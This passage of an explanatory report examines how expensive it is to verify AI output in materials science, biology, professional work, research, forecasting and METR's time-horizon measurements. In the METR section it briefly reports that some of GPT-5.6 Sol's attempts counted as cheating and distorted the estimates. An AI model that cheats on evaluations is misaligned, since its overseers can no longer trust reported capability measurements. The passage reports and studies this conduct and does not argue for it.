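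The correction doesn't settle whether partly disordered versions of a target should count as successes. The team counted them, whereas Leeman's group regards a disordered crystal as a different material from the ordered one. The count of 36 is acceptable evidence that the robots can follow a recipe and usually get roughly the intended compound, but much weaker evidence of how many new materials they found. The robots worked for 17 days, and the published record took more than two years to reflect what they had made.

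### Testing 34 predictions

Di Gianluca's group has since tried a more direct test. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together with an electric arc. They then held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week so the atoms could settle into order. The team compared the samples' X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered models.

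Only eight of the 34 attempts produced an ordered crystal that was either the predicted one or a close relative. Ten produced disordered versions of the prediction, eleven produced several separate substances, one produced a different kind of mixed crystal, and the team could not identify the products of the other four. Three of the eight ordered crystals were already known. Three of the 34 attempts met the strictest standard for a new material, which is an ordered compound whose composition nobody had reported before.

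The databases also disagreed about whether 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one of them were stable. For two compounds, their estimates differed by about four times the typical stability margin of the crystals that did form, so at least one estimate was badly wrong. A researcher can find this kind of error without a laboratory by comparing two simulators' estimates for the same compound.

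Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that three simple computational filters would have removed most of the failures. The filters kept a compound only if one database placed it below the stability limit, a program predicted less than a 20% chance of disorder, and a calculation of atomic vibrations did not show it to be unstable. Eleven compounds passed, including all eight successes. Applying the filters first would have cut the attempts per new material from about eleven to fewer than four.

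That figure is probably too optimistic, because the team chose the filters after seeing which compounds had formed. Others need to try the same filters on new predictions. Results elsewhere vary widely. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 compounds they had predicted within one well-understood chemical family, while Narayan and colleagues made none of their 15. A simulator's reliability in one family of materials is therefore poor evidence of its reliability in another.

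An experiment can also fail to give an answer. Two of the 34 targets contain iron and cobalt, neighbors in the periodic table that scatter X-rays almost identically. The predicted ordering of these metals would have added lines to the X-ray pattern at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest line. The ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well, so the team could not tell whether it had made the predicted crystals.

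Checking whether a compound was new required no laboratory work, but it was easy to get wrong. One database labelled a compound "theoretical" even though chemists had already made it, and the team found several earlier reports, including one from 1974, only in a second, more thorough search. The team used Anthropic's Claude to search the literature, write analysis code and run fits, but made the final choices about each structure themselves.

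### Three ways to check a biology protocol

An AI model can write a protocol, the instructions for a laboratory experiment, in about a minute. People can check it by comparing it with a reference that scientists trust, by having an expert read it, or by running the experiment.

| Check | Typical time for one protocol | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Seconds to minutes | Can reject a good protocol that differs from the reference |
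| Reading by an expert | Minutes to hours | Experts disagree, and can't foresee every failure |
| Running the experiment | Days to months | A failure may be the fault of the person or the equipment |

Comparing generated protocols with published ones was the first kind of check to be automated. When the *BioPlanner* (2023) team began its work, it knew of no clear way to judge a generated protocol except by hand. The team turned published protocols into something like computer code so that a program could compare a model's steps with the original ones.

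*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from cases in which a scientist adapted a published protocol for a new experiment. Changing one step often requires changing others. Someone who halves the size of a sample, for example, may need less of every later ingredient and a more sensitive instrument at the end. The benchmark gives a model the published protocol and the scientist's question, and a model judge compares the answer with a list of points drawn from the scientist's own changes.

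The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Always picking the best of Claude's ten answers to each question would still miss about a quarter of the points. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the models may do better on everyday changes.

The list of points took a lot of expert work to prepare. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years of laboratory experience reviewed each of the 149 tasks. For an earlier test, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and invented three realistic mistakes for each. Other experts reviewed the questions, and twelve more answered them to give a human score for comparison.

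The reference can also mislead, because a scientist's change shows one way to adapt a protocol, which may not be the best. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't test whether the models' suggestions would work in a laboratory. The judge was one of the nine models being evaluated, although a second judge gave similar scores.

*LabCompiler* (2026) used a model judge on another set of protocol tasks and had experts re-score 30% of the answers. On every task, the average expert score was within two percentage points of the judge's, so the judge showed little overall bias. Averages can agree even when the judge is too generous to some answers and too harsh to others, so this is better evidence about the ranking of models than about the verdict on any single protocol.

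Experts can judge a protocol without a reference, but this takes longer and they often disagree. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) introduces ProtoPilot, a system that writes protocols and runs them on laboratory robots. For each of 34 requests, three experts ranked the protocols written by seven systems, so each expert had to compare 238 protocols. If each protocol took ten minutes, an invented figure, the experts would have needed about 119 hours in total.

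One expert ranked ProtoPilot's protocol first for 91.2% of the requests, another for 82.4% and the third for 38.2%. Agreement among their rankings was 0.495, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). ProtoPilot's developers attribute the gap to differences in the experts' strictness, but strictness alone doesn't explain it well, because even a strict expert who ranks seven protocols has to put one of them first. All three experts ranked ProtoPilot first more often than any other system, so their judgement is useful for choosing between systems but is a weak basis for judging whether a particular protocol is good.

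### A trial with 153 novices

Running an experiment is the most convincing check and the hardest to do well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory.

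From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

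The trial also needed a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, ethical approval and people to judge the results. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples and shuffled them so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell who had used AI. The researchers registered their main question before the trial started, so they couldn't choose a more favorable one afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance, and the trial can't show that AI help was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

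By a standard approximation, the trial would have needed about 315 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. After months of laboratory work, it was still possible that the help cut a beginner's chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

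Partial progress gave a clearer signal. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also finished one of the tasks about six days sooner on average. Recording each step takes little extra work once the participants are in the laboratory, and it provides information about people who never finish. But reaching an early step matters only if it leads to success later, which the trial couldn't establish.

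A failure in the laboratory doesn't show what went wrong. A beginner may fail because the AI model's instructions were bad, because she asked the wrong question, or because her hands were unsteady. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much of the skill is easier to show than to describe. A study of written protocols could have assessed the instructions separately from the participants' manual skill, but it couldn't have measured whether the instructions helped.

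The results also went out of date quickly. When the researchers published them in February 2026, the models in the trial already had successors, and models have improved further since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for more advanced systems. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model within days of its release, while another trial like this one would take most of a year.

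### Biology questions with an answer key

Some biological work consists of analysing data that have already been collected, such as measurements from a tumour. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes *SpatialBench-Long*, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives such data and has to reach a particular scientific conclusion. The agent chooses its answer from a fixed vocabulary, for example to state which cell types are more common in one region than in another, so a program can mark it right or wrong.

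The three best combinations of model and software each succeeded in 8 of 72 runs, or 11.1%. A run with GPT-5.5 cost about $2.05, so one correct answer cost around $18, with marking almost free. Grok 4.3 cost about two cents a run and succeeded three times in 72, or about 47 cents for each correct answer, but all three successes were on the same one of the 24 tasks. Even when attempts and checking are cheap, repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and Grok's runs gave no evidence of that on the other 23 tasks.

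Writing the answer key was much harder than using it. Diks and colleagues tried to reproduce published claims from the raw data, had other scientists review them, and dropped many because they didn't reproduce reliably. The program can also reject a valid conclusion that the benchmark's creators hadn't foreseen, since the same data can support several conclusions.

Checking whether an agent can recover a conclusion that scientists have already confirmed takes little work, because an answer key exists. But if an agent reports an unexpected pattern in a new set of tumours, there is no key, and somebody has to repeat the analysis and perhaps collect more samples, as the benchmark's creators did for each claim they kept.

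### Robotic laboratories

Robots could reduce the labour in that work. With ProtoPilot, software can check much of a protocol before the robot moves any liquid, including whether the commands are valid and safe for the machine. An expert can then read the protocols that pass, and the robot can run them. In one laboratory test, 93 of 96 bacterial colonies gave a DNA fragment of the expected size, which is strong evidence that this procedure worked. The test doesn't show whether the system's other protocols work, and a fragment of the right size can still contain sequence errors.

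Robots can't yet do every laboratory step. In a test of how well software assigns laboratory work, *LabCompiler* divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work. In the reference answers, machines do 376 of these units and people do 267. An experiment that needs a person halfway through can't run unattended overnight, however fast the other steps are.

*BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes another robotic system, still relied on people to assess the system's written protocols. It scored 376 protocols from the system and a rival on a 100-point checklist. Software helped, but experts reviewed the assessments and confirmed the final scores.

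Robots help most with questions that a quick, clear measurement can answer, such as whether a colony contains a particular piece of DNA, which of 500 mixtures glows brightest, or whether cells are still alive the next day. A machine can repeat these measurements hundreds of times with little extra labour, and repetition shows how much of the variation is due to chance. Automation also makes it practical to try many AI-written protocols and keep the ones that work.

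A robot can't shorten the time needed to answer many other questions. Cells that divide once a day need ten days to multiply a thousandfold. To learn whether a treatment slows ageing in mice, researchers have to wait for the mice to age. A robot might show within a week that a drug kills tumour cells in a dish, but doctors need years of patient records to learn whether it helps people live longer.

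## What does expert review of research, strategy and professional work cost?

Instruments can measure whether a crystal formed or a colony contains the right DNA, but none can measure whether a legal brief is persuasive or a research question is worth a year of someone's time.

People judge research, strategy and professional work in three main ways. In a blind comparison, experts rank two or more versions without knowing who made them. This takes little preparation but needs an expert for every new piece of work. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. This takes a lot of work, but other people or a model judge can then apply the rubric many times. The last method is to wait and see, for example, whether a legal brief wins its case or other researchers use a finding. Waiting takes few working hours, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

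### Blind comparison in 44 occupations

OpenAI used blind comparison for GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and industrial engineering (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each.

OpenAI hired more experts from the same occupations to grade the work on 220 of the tasks. Each grader saw the request, any reference files and at least two unlabelled products, and ranked the products. The graders may sometimes have guessed which products came from a model, since OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

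Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, worth $361 at the median wage for their occupation. Grading a model's version took 109 minutes, or $86, so checking cost about a quarter as much as doing the task by hand. Both dollar figures are too low because the experts would have charged more than the median wage.

Scoring one model this way would take about a year of full-time work, assuming an hour per comparison, which is less than the average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders could rank several models' work together, which would have reduced the total time.

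Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what a professional would save by asking a model first, reviewing its work, and doing the task herself if the work wasn't good enough. GPT-5's attempt cost about 76 cents and won 39% of its comparisons with the human version. The expected cost is therefore:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

GPT-5's attempt was 474 times cheaper than the professional's work, but the whole procedure saves only 15%. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the same procedure costs about $402, which is more than it costs to do the task without a model.

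Newer models score much higher on GDPval. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026. If 85% of a model's work met the professional's standard and the other costs stayed the same, the expected cost would fall to about $141. Review would make up 61% of that cost, compared with 28% for GPT-5.

These savings are probably overestimates. A GDPval grader can compare the model's work with a human expert's, but a professional who uses a model to avoid doing the task can't, so she may take longer to judge the work or miss more of its faults. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. When other experts re-rated the GPT-5 products that had lost, they called about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Those were nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. If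 each such mistake did $10,000 of damage (an invented figure), a business that used the work without reviewing it would lose about $180 per task on average, twice the price of a review.

GDPval's requests were also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. In ordinary work, someone has to spend time writing the full request or let the model search for the context.

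Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a harder test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one task, a model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts about a company purchase. The best model succeeded on 12% of the work, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law. At a 12% success rate, an expert would need to review more than eight attempts on average to find a good one.

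Later versions of GDPval mostly compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted the tasks and rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra should win about 44% of comparisons between the two. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects. Neither figure shows whether a client could use the work without changes.

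### When experts disagree

Pairs of GDPval graders who judged the same product agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie from one grader and a winner from the other as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five points below the rate at which humans agreed with each other, but the gap is small partly because the humans agreed so little. The automatic grader agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models. Human graders also agreed with each other less as models improved, because stronger models' work is harder to tell from an expert's.

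Money can buy more of an expert's time, but it can remove only some kinds of disagreement. Suppose one product in each pair really is better, and each grader picks it with probability a. Ignoring ties, two independent graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a = 0.82. A majority vote of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time at three times the price, and a vote of five would be right about 96% of the time at five times the price.

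But the graders would also agree 71% of the time if nobody made mistakes and 82% of experts preferred one product and 18% the other. Some might care most about accuracy and others about layout. Hiring more graders would then only measure the split more precisely. The agreement rate can't show whether graders disagree because of mistakes or preferences. One way to find out is to show them each other's reasons. A grader who overlooked a wrong total will usually change her mind, while one who prefers shorter reports probably won't.

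Scientists disagree about research in the same way. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

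Those two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they have about 12 in common, they disagree on about 25 papers. They agree on the other 75, but two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would agree on about 62.

### Rubrics for 20 research papers

A rubric can reduce disagreement by replacing one large judgement with many small ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI research. An agent receives a published machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results.

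The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This is divided into smaller requirements, and a judge marks the most specific ones as passed or failed, such as whether the code trains a particular model with the settings the paper gives. Each higher requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, an attempt that scores 75% on a branch with weight 2 and 0% on a branch with weight 1 gets (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%.

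The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail items, about 416 per paper. The team kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Checking 416 items at 15 minutes each would take 104 hours. In practice, human grading took tens of hours per attempt.

Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it, often over several rounds. The authors' help mattered because papers leave out details, and somebody has to decide which of those details a faithful copy must include. Each rubric took many tens of hours over several weeks. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help.

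Rubrics still depend on expert judgement to choose the items and their weights, and Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid. Experts make these choices once, before grading starts, so the same standard applies to every attempt.

Starace and colleagues assumed that a human grader would need 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt. That is three times the roughly $400 it cost to have OpenAI's o1 model make the attempt. A judge running on the smaller o3-mini model graded an attempt for $66. Its F1 score against human verdicts was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. F1 combines the share of a grader's passes that were correct with the share of real passes it found. The judge was wrong on about one item in six, which matters less for an average over hundreds of items than for a single item.

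Suppose a rubric takes 50 hours to write, which costs $5,000 at the same $100 hourly rate. Grading one attempt with the model judge brings the total to $5,066. If an expert could grade equally well without a rubric for $1,200 per attempt, the rubric would start to save money with the fifth attempt. By the hundredth, the average cost would be $116 per attempt.

PaperBench also had an advantage that new research lacks. The papers already existed, so their authors knew what a successful attempt should produce.

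### Two AI-written research papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions with no public answers. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. For each question, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits and time on specialised chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

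One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it handles well.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. The team read the agents' logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. A program that reran the code and compared the numbers would have found little wrong. It could have caught one serious fault: both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was enough for rejection.

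The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the choice of data, the reasoning from results to conclusions, and how little the papers added to earlier work. For example, the agent working on tables tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. That conclusion would not follow even if every number in the experiments were correct, and Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called it "a huge leap".

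David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. He also found little justification for the size and coverage of the training data. To make these objections, a reviewer has to know which traits a serious study would include and what other measures were available. A test suite could raise them only if somebody had foreseen each choice and written a rule about it.

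AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents asked other models to review their drafts, and one review also called the traits hand-picked. But the reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

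Each expert review took days, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question, so the team could study only two papers. The team also spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Team members still disagreed about why the agents had failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on their early conclusions.

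The reviewers weren't neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Several of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes when the team repeated one of the tests, which makes it less likely that the first set-up was to blame. The reviewers' specific objections are strong evidence that these papers were poor, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

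### Which stages of research can a program check?

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do research with little human help. It ranks checks by strength, with formal proof first, followed by tests that run code and by physical measurements. Human judgement is near the bottom, along with a model's opinion of its own work.

Programs can check much of the coding and experimental stages. They can rerun an experiment and compare the numbers if the developers release what is needed. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so without it a second run may give a different result even if nobody made a mistake.

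Research is easiest to check when its goal can be measured directly. FunSearch, an earlier system for finding mathematical constructions, has a language model propose programs and uses another program to score them. If the goal is to make a model train faster, much of the checking can be done by timing the training run.

The choice of an idea is harder to check. Only 38% of the systems had a reported method for checking whether an idea was new. A program can search for similar papers but may miss some, just as the materials researchers overlooked a 1974 report. Someone then has to decide whether the difference from earlier work matters.

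Interpretations and write-ups of results are also hard to check automatically. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, but an expert may have to read it to see whether it supports the claim. Ding and colleagues report that most agents that turn data into written analyses grade their own work.

Nine of the systems could run a whole research cycle and feed the results into the next one. Only one of them used an external check inside that cycle that counted as valid in the survey, and that system predates language-model agents. The survey's percentages are rough because the sample is small and two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code.

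*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) divides reviewing into novelty, significance and validity. An expert can sometimes form a first opinion on novelty and significance from an abstract and knowledge of the field. Validity often takes more work, because the reviewer has to trace each claim to its evidence and find unstated assumptions, and every new reader has to repeat this.

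Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking its claims, evidence and assumptions. The author would draw the diagram once, and later readers could check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype but gives no measurements of the time it saves. For the paper on tables, a blueprint could have shown clearly that a sweeping claim rested on a few failed signals, but a reader would still have to judge whether those signals were enough to support it.

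### Strategy

Suppose a company can either expand into Brazil or spend the same money on a new product. Experts can check parts of a strategy memo about this choice, such as its arithmetic, its estimate of the Brazilian market and whether it considers how competitors will respond. They can also say which of two memos is more convincing, which is how GDPval's graders judged documents, but a convincing memo can recommend a bad decision.

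A company may wait five years to see the result of a major decision, and Catalini and colleagues count that delay as a cost. If the company makes one such decision a year using the same reasoning, it will have made five more by the time it learns how the first turned out. A mistake in that reasoning could affect all six.

Even then, the company sees only the outcome of the option it chose. If the Brazilian business earns $10 million, nobody knows whether the new product would have earned $2 million or $50 million. Medical researchers deal with this problem by giving a treatment to some patients and not others. A retailer can do something similar by trying a new layout in 50 of its 100 shops, but a company can't run such a test on a single decision like whether to buy a competitor.

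Luck also makes a good record hard to interpret. A skilled strategist who makes the right choice 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten decisions right. Someone who tosses a coin and is right 50% of the time has a 17% chance.

By a standard approximation, a reviewer would need the results of about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of recognising the strategist's skill, with a 5% risk of mistaking a coin-tosser for a skilled strategist. At one major decision every five years, that would take 750 years. Adding expert reviewers wouldn't shorten this, because they would still have to wait for the results.

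### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence sooner by asking many smaller questions whose answers will become known, such as whether Brazil's central bank will raise interest rates by June. Each participant gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the answer is known.

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while somebody who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

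If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The average is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate.

The result of one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.22. The better forecaster leads by only 0.01 per question on average, while the gap on a single question typically varies by about 0.09 by chance. It takes about 340 similar, independent questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than chance.

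Forecasting tournaments can include hundreds of questions a year. Starting in 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran one with thousands of volunteers. The best, whom psychologist Philip Tetlock's team called superforecasters, kept doing well in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions at little cost, but their answers can't be scored until the events happen. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but then the answers may be in a model's training data. In 2024, expert forecasters outperformed the best language models in the first results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Models have improved a lot since then, so this ranking may no longer hold.

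Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve co-authors to forecast what the agents would achieve. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Neither did, so the Brier score was 0.09. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the agents would produce some finding of interest to the original authors. They did, so the score was 0.16. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents resolved all but one of the obstacles they met. These forecasts were easy to check because the experiments ended within days.

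Strategic questions rarely resolve so clearly. A company choosing between expanding into Brazil and launching a new product could ask forecasters how much each would earn. It could later score only the forecast for the option it chose. A forecaster's good record on other questions would be some evidence that the forecast for the rejected option was reasonable, but the company couldn't check that forecast directly.

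## Does checking stay cheaper as tasks grow?

As AI systems take on longer tasks, whether checking the work still takes less effort than producing it depends on how the effort of checking grows with task length. This growth differs greatly between types of checks.

### Four ways checking cost can grow

Suppose an AI system does one task that would take a skilled person an hour and another that would take a hundred hours. If each ends in a single number and somebody already knows the right answer, checking the AI's number against it takes a minute for either task.

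Reading all of the work takes time in proportion to its length. GDPval's graders took about a quarter as long to judge a product as professionals took to make it. At that rate, a reviewer needs 15 minutes for a one-hour task and 25 hours for a hundred-hour task. Lean's kernel also has to check a whole proof, but it runs on a computer, so a proof a hundred times as long may take only a few more minutes to check.

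When parts of the work affect each other, checking can grow faster than the task. Suppose each hour of work produces four parts of a program, and a reviewer spends a minute checking each pair of parts for conflicts. One hour of work produces 6 pairs, which take 6 minutes to check. A hundred hours of work produce 400 parts and 79,800 pairs, which take 1,330 hours to check, about 13 times as long as the work. Engineers try to prevent this by limiting which parts can affect each other. If each part interacts with only three others, 400 parts make 600 pairs, and the reviewer needs 10 hours.

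Some checks require a wait that no effort can shorten. A company that changes its prices may need a year to learn whether customers leave, and the wait is the same whether its analyst spent one hour or a hundred on the decision.

| Check | One-hour task | Hundred-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the final answer with a known one | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Reading all of the work | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
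| Comparing every part with every other part | 6 minutes | 1,330 hours |
| Waiting for customers to react | 1 year | 1 year |

These are costs for one candidate, and longer tasks usually need more candidates. Suppose the system gets each hour's worth of work right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the result. It then finishes a hundred-hour task correctly 0.6% of the time, so it needs about 169 attempts on average. If an attempt costs $2 for each hour of work, a correct answer costs about $33,800, even if checking the final answer is free.

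If a program can check each hour's work separately, the system repeats only the hours that fail, does about 105 hours of work in total, and spends about $211. So the cost of a long task depends heavily on whether a cheap check works partway through or only at the end.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, which compared automatic tests with maintainers' judgements, also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, according to the curve.

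For example, suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of nine-hour tasks. The curve depends on the ratio between task lengths, so it crosses 50% at three hours, which is three times one hour and a third of nine. This three-hour horizon is measured in human time, and the model might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes.

Programs score most of these tasks, so marking another attempt costs little. Making the tasks is much more expensive, partly because METR has to measure how long they take people. If three people each try a one-hour task at $100 an hour, that costs $300. A hundred-hour task would cost $30,000 and take each of them two and a half weeks, and some of them might fail.

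Long tasks with measured times are therefore rare. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR had increased the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had a measured human time, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

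METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection of tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model solved three of them, the standard 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

Cheating makes this worse. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A few cheated attempts can change the top of the curve substantially when only a handful of tasks determine it.

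### How reliable is the trend?

METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

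Such errors don't affect doubling times, which depend only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, horizons of 2 and 4 hours become 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which is still one doubling. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

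The choice of analysis method also affects the estimates more as models approach the longest tasks in the collection. METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

Equal proportional increases in task length don't add equal difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that took people 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

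METR released its next update on 20 November. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it estimated human completion times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

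Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers had to read the designs to judge them and didn't consider any useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR could extend its collection with such tasks only by giving up some of the easy checking that had made the original tasks practical.

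### Long tasks that a program can score

Other researchers have tried to make tasks longer while keeping the checks automatic. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 46 tasks, such as repairing a program that finds heatwaves in climate data. For each task, the researchers built a complete but broken project, a solution that earns full marks, and hidden tests. They kept these 46 tasks from the 120 candidates they generated.

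A program scores several parts of each task and takes a weighted average, much as PaperBench's rubrics do. Only 6.4% of the 782 runs reached the pass mark of 0.95, but another 62.8% made some measurable progress. A pass/fail check would have given that 62.8% the same result as the runs that made none.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the collection to 77 tasks and gave agents three hours instead of 90 minutes, with a check every 30 minutes. Thirty of the new tasks each start from a working scientific or engineering program. The agent sees six examples of what the program does and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Three hidden examples then test the result. The original program supplies the right answers, as the old version of Bun did for the port to Rust.

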